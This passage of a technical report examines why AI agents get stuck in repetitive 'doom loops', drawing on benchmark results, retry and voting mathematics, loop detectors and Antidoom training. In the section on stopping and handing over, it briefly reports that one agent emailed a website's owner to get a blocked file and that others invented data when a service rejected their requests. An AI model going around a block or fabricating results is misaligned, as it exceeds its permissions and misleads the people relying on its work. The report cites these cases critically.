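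This works because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word. Few agent tasks are like that. When compaction removed the record of Qwen3-8B's latest tool call, the model became far more likely to repeat it. Shortening the history can therefore cause some failures while preventing others, because an agent needs a record of what it has tried, even if keeping the full text of each failure makes the next one more likely.

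### Repeated mistakes in less artificial tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, by searching for cases in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that these made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

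These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents loop overall. The category is also wider than looping. It includes plans that earlier errors made too long and failures that the agent blamed on the wrong cause. The researchers point out that whether a step in such tasks was a mistake is often a matter of judgement.

Size was a poor guide to reliability in 900 recorded runs from late 2025, in which three models worked with files, text, spreadsheets and databases. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Granite 4 Small has 32 billion, yet Maverick did only marginally better on some tasks that involved uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 was more reliable than either, and reinforcement learning after pretraining probably accounts for more of its advantage than size does. But each model comes from a different developer, so many other differences in training could have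 contributed. Besides repetition, the failures included acting before checking what was there, substituting something else for a missing item, and being distracted by irrelevant text.

### Games built to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how agents behave in situations their training did not prepare them for. The ARC Prize Foundation made its 135 turn-based games by hand for this purpose. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses.

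Models that were recent in spring 2026 could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 of their runs. The models often noticed what an action did, such as rotate an object, but didn't work out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and used their moves to test rules that didn't apply.

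Early success could reinforce a false belief. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Based on that belief, it planned to click on every target on the second level, and it never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea but kept proposing others without settling on one. The analysis includes no count of loops, but in both patterns the agent gets plenty of feedback and makes little progress.

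Scores then rose very quickly. These are some of the results on ARC Prize's leaderboard:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
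| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A model from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, scored under 3% on the benchmark, even though it was released after GPT-6 had nearly completed the same benchmark. Agents built on small models may therefore keep failing in unfamiliar situations long after the best models have stopped. The gap could come from training as much as from size.

Part of the rise in the top scores came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. In the other, the harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's model has several levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers tested all of them:

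| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7% at the bottom of the first column, which is still a large improvement. With only its notes, GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher the more it reasoned, although a little reasoning was worse than none. When it kept its reasoning, the amount of reasoning hardly affected its score.

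This seems to conflict with the running totals, where models did well without their earlier reasoning. The difference is probably that a model can recalculate a sum from the words in its context, while an agent that forgets how a game works has to rediscover it. Discarding earlier reasoning can therefore remove everything the agent has learned, along with any mistakes.

Action counts give some indirect evidence about loops. With its reasoning carried forward and effort at the maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent that repeated a useless sequence of moves many times would be very unlikely to use so few actions. The model might still have repeated ideas in its hidden reasoning, which action counts don't measure.

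The games also have deterministic rules and fixed goals, as ARC Prize notes, which makes them more predictable than most settings where agents work. The scores don't measure how different the games were from the models' training data. Some of the games are public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar ones. High scores would then show that training can cover this kind of novelty, but they would be weaker evidence about how models handle situations that no developer had anticipated.

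### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it is expected to complete half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, so it measures the task's difficulty. The agent is usually several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

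Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but warns against taking the second literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to be more precise, and in May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

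In November, METR published new measurements on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

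The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might really be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

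The error rate also doesn't fall steadily as the time horizon lengthens. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

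These measurements set an upper limit on how often agents get permanently stuck in loops. An agent that never leaves a loop fails its task, so if it completes half of its week-long tasks, at most half of its runs can have ended in a loop. The true share is presumably much lower, since agents also fail for other reasons. The results also bear on LeCun's argument. A week of programming takes an agent many thousands of tokens. If it made one fatal error per hundred tokens, its chance of getting through even 2,000 would be about one in 500 million. The best agents must therefore make far fewer mistakes than that, or repair most of them.

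### Average success and consistency

Two agents can both have a 50% success rate and behave differently. One always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance of completing any task on each attempt. The first is far easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Real agents fall in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

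"Always" here usually means only six out of six, because METR normally runs each task six times. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs, yet if it did the same task every day for a year, it would fail about 36 times. Six runs are too few to distinguish an agent that never gets stuck from one that gets stuck every few weeks.

Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because the risk isn't constant and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure and would be very sensitive to faulty ones. METR expects horizons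 at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

The tasks that agents can complete at a given reliability seem to be much shorter at work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's data were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

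Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from another index of ability. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to attribute entirely to these problems, and real requests are often vaguer than benchmark tasks.

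### Work without an easy check

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's agents perform in its own research. The results vary greatly with the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models.

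The research group Epoch AI graded models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

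Agents that relied on a first attempt stopped too early, whereas an agent in a doom loop continues when it should stop. Both faults may come from misjudging how much progress has been made. A change that makes agents more likely to stop could reduce loops but make early stopping worse. Woo and colleagues saw a similar problem in small models, most of which stopped after an error that a simple retry would have fixed.

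METR's new tasks also include some that require judgement. Faisal reports that when models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, the staff found none of the designs good enough. The best, from Claude Opus 5.5, was graded "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. There are only a few such tasks, so they are better evidence of a weakness than of how fast it is shrinking.

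### A forecast from early 2025

The forum post *A Bear Case*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5, argued that language models would remain useful tools but not become capable agents. It reported that agents playing games at the time kept getting caught in loops and escaped only by luck. It predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in the environments they trained on, but that they would fail badly anywhere else.

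The forecast was based on the idea that a model solves a problem only if its training data contain a solution to that problem or to a very similar one. On this view, more training adds solutions and makes the model useful for slightly more tasks, but a long task eventually leads to a situation that no stored solution fits, and the agent then gets stuck in a loop.

For about a year, the results on unfamiliar games fitted this account. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 treated new games as versions of old ones and scored next to nothing. GPT-6 and its competitors then completed almost every game, in fewer actions than most people need. The claim that game-playing agents leave loops only by accident is no longer true of the best models, and the forecast that agents would fail outside their training environments looks wrong for games of this kind. The forecast could be defended only if the developers had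 trained their models on very similar games.

The post's forecast was more accurate for work that is hard to check. It predicted that training with automatically checked rewards would not carry over well to such work, and tests by METR and Epoch show that the best models are still weaker there. But an average of 65% on Epoch's tasks is considerably better than the complete failure the post described, and models have improved on METR's judgement tasks within a year. The author acknowledged being unsure of the forecast.

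### Loop rates in the strongest models

Researchers have counted loops in some leading commercial models, though not the newest ones. Duan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly ever repeated sentences, whereas *Same Context, Different Agents* found that GPT-5.5 looped in most of its long data-analysis tasks. The results differ so much mainly because Duan and colleagues counted text repeated within one response, while *Same Context, Different Agents* counted repeated actions, some of which were sensible.

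The evidence described here for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is indirect, because time horizons, game scores and Epoch's grades all measure success. These results imply that loops now rarely ruin the tasks tested, but they don't give a rate, and a low rate is easy to miss. If an agent gets stuck once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of showing no loops.

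## How far tools, retries and outside checks reduce it

Developers can often make an agent more reliable without changing the model, by giving it tools, letting it try again or comparing several attempts. For example, a calculator could have kept the running totals that Qwen3-32B lost track of within 15 turns.

### What a tool changes

A tool can correctly perform steps that the model sometimes gets wrong. It can also give the model new information, such as whether a program passes its tests.

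To measure the first effect, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave four models the same puzzles with and without Python. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes 511 moves with nine disks and 8,191 with 13. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. Without Python, the models had to write out every move. With Python, they wrote a program and an interpreter ran it. Each model had five attempts at each size, and for puzzles with 9, 11 and 13 pieces the scores were the same at all three sizes:

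| Model | Hanoi, text only | Hanoi, with Python | Blocks World, text only | Blocks World, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Output limits explain some of the failures without Python. DeepSeek-V3 could write only about 8,000 tokens, too few to list the 8,191 moves needed for 13 disks. But it also failed with nine disks, even though the 511 moves needed should have fitted. In another condition, the models wrote program-like code and then worked through it themselves, and again none of them solved Hanoi with nine or more disks. Since writing the code wasn't enough, the gain with Python came from running it exactly.

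A model that can use Python can still fail by writing the wrong program. With Python, DeepSeek-V3 solved Blocks World once in five attempts at every size, including the three-block version, which it solved four times out of five without Python. In a third puzzle, where two rows of checkers have to change places, no model succeeded at any size tested, with or without Python, although a simple search program can solve the small versions.

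In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models a finished solver for puzzles that involve reordering a list by swapping neighbouring items, so the models did not have to write one. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time on their own and 76% to 94% with the solver. The remaining failures came from passing information between the model and the solver, for example by copying the list wrongly. Few developers have a perfect solver for their task, so these gains are an upper limit. Circular reasoning was involved in 11% of the failures without the solver, so most of what the solver prevented was ordinary error, such as losing track of the order of the list.

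The second benefit of tools, new information, matters more for loops. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that a model working on competition mathematics used code more often to explore the problem, for example by working out small cases to find a pattern, than to perform a precise calculation. A model that can't identify the next step can run code like this instead of restating the problem, and the result gives it new text to continue from.

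### Unfamiliar tools

A tool can itself be unfamiliar to an agent. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found that a model trained only on correct tool calls favoured tools similar to those in its training data. Training the model to try out a tool before relying on it made calls to the least familiar tools succeed much more often. This approach suits a search tool better than a payment tool, because a trial payment has real consequences.

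Training a model to reason better doesn't necessarily make it use tools more reliably. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that such training led to more calls to tools that didn't exist or didn't fit the request when models had no tool available, or only an irrelevant one. In an agent, each of these failed calls would stay in the context, where the model could copy it.

### Small steps and majority votes

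If no tool can do a whole task, the harness may be able to divide it into small steps and have the model attempt each one several times. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It completes 1,000 steps without a mistake with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If the model tries each step three times and the harness takes the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two tries are wrong:

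$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then about 74%. With five tries per step, it is about 99%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting positions. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one led every other by three votes.

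If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree, an answer that needs a lead of $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote had a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of four would give a 99% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini usually made closer to one mistake in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

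Dividing the task into single moves was essential. If the model had written 100 moves at a time with 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of its answers would have been entirely correct. The computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer. Short calls also keep earlier wrong answers out of the context, where they could cause further mistakes through self-conditioning.

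MAKER discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong. In one of them, the model treated a disk that lay under another as free to move. It then found several legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and repeated the same analysis until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Discarding the answer and asking again ended the loop, so the model didn't have to escape it on its own.

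The researchers supplied the strategy, and a short program can solve the puzzle exactly. The result therefore shows that voting can make a long sequence of known steps reliable, but not that it helps an agent find those steps. In a preliminary experiment, the model also chose how to divide the task. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it was correct 95% of the time with six-digit numbers.

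### When the tries share a mistake

Voting can lower accuracy when the right answer isn't the model's most likely one. If the model is right 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer 23% of the time.

A model that gets 99% of steps right may make some of its mistakes on every try, and voting can't correct those. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one the model always misreads, and its other mistakes are independent across tries. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then can't exceed $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, however many votes the harness collects. If all its mistakes were of this kind, voting would leave the chance of success at $0.99^{1000}$, or 0.004%.

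Repeated attempts are more likely to share a mistake when the input is unfamiliar, because the model may apply the nearest familiar pattern every time. A mistake on a familiar step may instead be an accident of random sampling that another try avoids. If the model treats a new game as Tetris in most of its attempts, a majority vote won't correct the error.

MAKER came close to this problem once. In an earlier test on 10,000 random moves, two runs never both made a mistake on the same move. But in the full run, one move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for this move, the model read the list from the wrong end.

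*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, expresses the cost of shared mistakes as a number of effective votes. If $N$ attempts have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. As *Odds Law* (2026) notes, the value can never exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand attempts are worth only about ten. The same paper proves that correlation alone doesn't make voting fail. With enough votes, the majority is still right as long as the shared causes never push the chance of a correct vote below one half.

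*Model Capability Dominates* found that varying the attempts by giving each one a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't help.

Using different models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few options, but the shared errors made voting less useful. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

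### Checking the answer

At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a majority vote often failed to select it. An outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can identify a right answer even if only one attempt produced it. In the example with 1,000 steps, an agent with three independent tries at each step would succeed 99.9% of the time with a perfect check, compared with 74% with a majority vote. If the agent makes the same mistake on every try, the check can't supply the right answer, but it does show that the agent has failed.

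*Escalate on Failure* (2026) reports what happened when a system kept trying to solve 225 programming exercises. It made four quick attempts, then switched the same model to reasoning mode, and finally turned to a second model:

| Try | Method | Exercises left | Solved on this try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quick | 225 | 38% |
| 2 | Quick | 140 | 60% |
| 3 | Quick | 56 | 38% |
| 4 | Quick | 35 | 20% |
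| 5 | Reasoning | 28 | 46% |
| 6 | Reasoning | 15 | 47% |
| 7 | Second model | 8 | 13% |

The success rate of quick attempts fell after the second try, partly because the system had already solved the easier exercises. That can't explain why the rate rose on the fifth try, which covered only exercises the model had failed four times. Retrying therefore seems to help more when something about the attempt changes, although 28 exercises are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

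### Retries in the same transcript

Harnesses often leave a failed attempt in the context when the agent tries again, so the second attempt is not independent of the first. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with a task of $T$ steps, all of which must succeed. The error rate per step is $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and a higher rate, $\varepsilon_1$, on every attempt after a failure. The chances of completing a first attempt and a later one are therefore

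$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T, \qquad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

and the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applies the model to a commercial coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The actual figure corresponds to a success rate of only 11.3% on each retry. Assuming eight steps per task, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry. At those rates, the agent would need 15 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with three if attempts were independent.

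This is weak evidence that failed attempts cause later ones to fail. Yang calculated $p_1$ from the three-attempt result, so the model was bound to match it. Differences between tasks could produce the same figures. If the agent can solve about 81% of the tasks, and has a 94% chance of success on each attempt at those, it will solve 76% on the first attempt and 81% within three, even if the context contains no record of the failures.

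Yang also gives figures for two agents that started each attempt with a clean context. One solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent. The other solved 26.8% on the first attempt and 44.1% within five, compared with an expected 79.0%. A clean context therefore doesn't make retries independent, because a problem that is hard on the first attempt is still hard on the fifth.

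Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and proves that this always helps in the theoretical model. The proof assumes that a clean retry is a new random draw. That assumption fails under greedy decoding, where the same context produces the same output, which is why deleting the failed step led to so much repetition in Gumaan's experiment. Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failure but should not contain the failed action. A short description of the failure meets both conditions.

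### Detecting a loop

The simplest loop detector counts identical actions. In OpenRouter's version, which developers have to switch on, the count for a tool rises when the model receives a result and then makes the same call again. Five identical calls sent at once count as one, because the model hasn't yet received a result. Calls to other tools in between don't reset the count, but a call to the same tool with different inputs does.

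Like other exact-match rules, the counter misses repeats that are reworded or have a new timestamp. Developers can partly fix this by choosing which inputs to compare, and they can exempt tools that an agent has good reason to call repeatedly.

A counter can react only after the agent has begun to repeat itself. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for an earlier sign in the entropy of the agent's actions, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to do next:

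$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

The entropy of a choice among four actions is 2 bits if all four are equally likely, but 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each. In agents that later looped, entropy began to fall below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. The researchers therefore used a statistical test to compare each agent's recent entropy with that of runs without loops, and treated a clear difference as a warning.

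Low entropy can also mean that the right action is obvious, so a warning doesn't prove that an agent is in trouble. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. The researchers tested two responses to the warning, raising the temperature and replacing the history with a summary:

| Model | Runs with a loop, no response | Higher temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
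| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented more loops than summaries did, but it reduced the accuracy of strong models more. Most of the loops remained in every case, so an early warning has limited use without a more effective response.

### Finding missing limits before the agent runs

In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published a program for finding unbounded cycles in an agent's code. It maps which parts of the agent can trigger which others, including connections that a software framework creates implicitly, and then checks whether a firm limit covers the whole of each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on one agent's turns if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

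In one confirmed case, a planner kept asking a model for a plan until it received one it could read, with no limit on the number of requests. In another, an assistant responded to each empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the context and calling the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, the context would fill with copies of the instruction.

The program's first stage flagged 340 cycles. A language model then filtered out most of the false alarms, leaving 74 cycles, including the 68 confirmed faults. The researchers didn't inspect every project by hand, so it is uncertain how many the program missed. The fix is usually simple, since a limit on steps, time or spending will end the cycle.

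### Stopping and handing over

Stopping a loop saves money and prevents further damage, but the task remains unfinished. When Gumaan blocked the exact text of failed calls, the model looped less but solved no more tasks. A developer who counts only loops could therefore mistake an agent that gives up quickly for one that works.

As the count rises, OpenRouter's detector can block the repeated call, run one turn on a stronger model, or stop the agent. The documentation warns that blocking alone may not be enough, because the model can keep requesting the blocked call. A stronger model is worth trying if the task is difficult, but it won't help if the agent lacks information it needs, such as a password.

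Whether to try again or call a person depends partly on cost. Suppose a further attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, and a person can finish the task at cost $h$. Trying once more and handing over only after a failure costs $c + (1-q)h$ on average. This is cheaper than handing over at once if

$$qh > c$$

If having a person do the task costs 20 times as much as an attempt by the agent, another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 5%. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the agent can tell when it has failed.

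An agent should hand the task to a person when it needs something only a person can provide, such as permission to open a file or a decision about what an ambiguous request means. It should also do so when the next action can't be undone, or when the situation is unfamiliar and no outside check exists, because the agent may make the same mistake on every attempt. The agent that emailed a website's owner to ask for a blocked file, and those that invented data when a service rejected their requests, should have stopped and reported the problem.

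A useful report describes what the agent tried, what happened and what it needs to continue. In OpenRouter's system, a stopped agent can resume when the user sends a new message. But the detector keeps its earlier count, so it still catches an agent that immediately repeats the same call.

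## Whether training can remove the failure

Loop detectors and step limits don't change the model. Training could prevent an agent from entering loops, or teach it to get out of them and continue its task. Whether training could eliminate doom loops depends on what "eliminate" means.

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an agent gets stuck on input $x$. The most modest aim is for the agent never to get stuck on the kinds of input that its training covered. A developer who also cares about unfamiliar inputs can set a limit $r$ on the average failure rate in use, where the inputs come from some distribution $Q$:

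$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[F(x)] \le r$$

A guarantee has to hold for each input separately, including any that an attacker chooses:

$$F(x) \le r \text{ for every } x$$

Even here, $r$ can't be exactly zero for a model that samples from all its tokens, because such a model has some tiny probability of writing anything, including a loop.

Tests can provide evidence about an agent's average loop rate. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a loop, its loop rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a loop, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. These bounds apply to the agent's real work only if the test inputs resemble it. Passing such tests can't guarantee that the agent will never loop, because it may still loop on an input that nobody tried.

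A guarantee against loops alone is easy to get, since a model that always stops after one word never loops, but avoiding loops while still finishing tasks is difficult.

### Training at the token where a loop starts

In 2020, Welleck and colleagues published unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give less probability to tokens that would repeat earlier text. Antidoom, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, changes the model's choice at a single point in each loop.

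The model first answers many prompts that tend to cause loops, using a low temperature. In each answer that loops, a program finds the token at which the model starts to repeat itself. If the model keeps writing "Wait, let me check the sum", this is the "Wait" that begins the second copy. The program keeps up to 20 other tokens that had a high probability at that point as alternatives. Each training example consists of the text before the repetition, the token that started it, which is marked as rejected, and the alternatives.

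For an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common rejected tokens were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". Together they started only about a quarter of the loops, so banning a few words would not prevent most loops. It would also harm the model, which needs words like "Wait" when it has good reason to change course. The developers therefore remove some of the training examples in which the most common tokens are rejected.

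Training raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token. *Jais 3*, which uses the same method, gives the formula. Let $\Delta_c$ be the raw score of alternative $c$ minus that of the rejected token, and let $C$ be the set of alternatives. The loss for one example is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,2-\Delta_c}\right)$$

The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the alternative scores no higher than the rejected token. It falls to 0 as the alternative's lead grows to 2, at which point the alternative is about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected token and stops affecting training. A second term penalises changes to the scores of the other tokens, so the model's predictions should otherwise stay much the same.

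Using many alternatives keeps training from replacing one overused token with another. Training also stops early, when on average about 35% of the alternatives score higher than the rejected token. That can be enough to prevent a loop under greedy decoding, which won't pick the rejected token if even one alternative scores higher.

Looping fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in the LFM model and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. For the LFM model, the whole procedure took two to three hours on at most eight processors. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. Liquid AI attributes the LFM model's gains entirely to reduced looping, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. After training, both models did best at low temperatures and worse near 1, so some of the apparent benefit of high temperatures had probably come from preventing loops.

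The method has limits even on familiar prompts. Longer training tended to damage the models and often created new loops. A round of training could also expose other tokens that set off loops in other places. A further round can target those tokens, but about one answer in 100 still looped in the published results.

### The same method in larger models

*Jais 3* reports loop rates for six models after each stage of training:

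| Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After Antidoom | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from 9,183 answers to 3,061 prompts, at three temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6. These temperatures were deliberately set below the recommended 0.7 and 1.0 to make the test harder. Before Antidoom, the models looped most at the lowest temperature, but afterwards looping increased slightly with temperature.

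Supervised fine-tuning had raised the average loop rate from 8.2% to 13.8%, and Antidoom then cut it to 1.2%. None of the test prompts were used in the Antidoom training, but they came from the same public datasets as the training prompts. The results are therefore good evidence that Antidoom works on familiar kinds of input, but weak evidence for unfamiliar ones.

Even if looping is rare in single answers, it can be common in tasks that take many model calls. If each of an agent's calls had a 0.6% chance of looping, the agent would have about a 70% chance of looping at least once in 200 calls. Most of an agent's calls are shorter and easier than these test questions, so the real risk is probably lower.

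### Failures that remain after the repetition stops

The Jais researchers measured success with the same detector they had used to select the training examples. It flags only exact repetition, so a model could pass while still getting stuck in some other way.

Lazaridis and colleagues suppressed repetition in Gemma 4 by altering individual neurons. The two smallest models looped less, even when they could write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. But on difficult factual questions, the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, often stopped repeating themselves exactly and instead corrected themselves endlessly. Suppressing repetition couldn't supply a missing fact, so one model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode, and wrote along the way that it was looping.

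Antidoom may cause some of the same substitution, but the higher benchmark scores suggest that many responses that would have looped now end in a finished answer. Antidoom raised the 7-billion-parameter Jais model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

The method also trains the model at the point where a loop begins, so it doesn't directly teach the model how to leave one. Another result from Pipis and colleagues shows how easily a model can learn to stay in a loop. On the star graph, a training walk normally jumps from the root back to the start 30% of the time. When they replaced one training walk in 1,000 with a walk that always jumped back, the trained model's probability of jumping back rose towards 100% as a loop went on.

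A perfect learner would do the same. After $k$ returns in a row, the probability that the walk is one of the endless ones is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.3^k}$$

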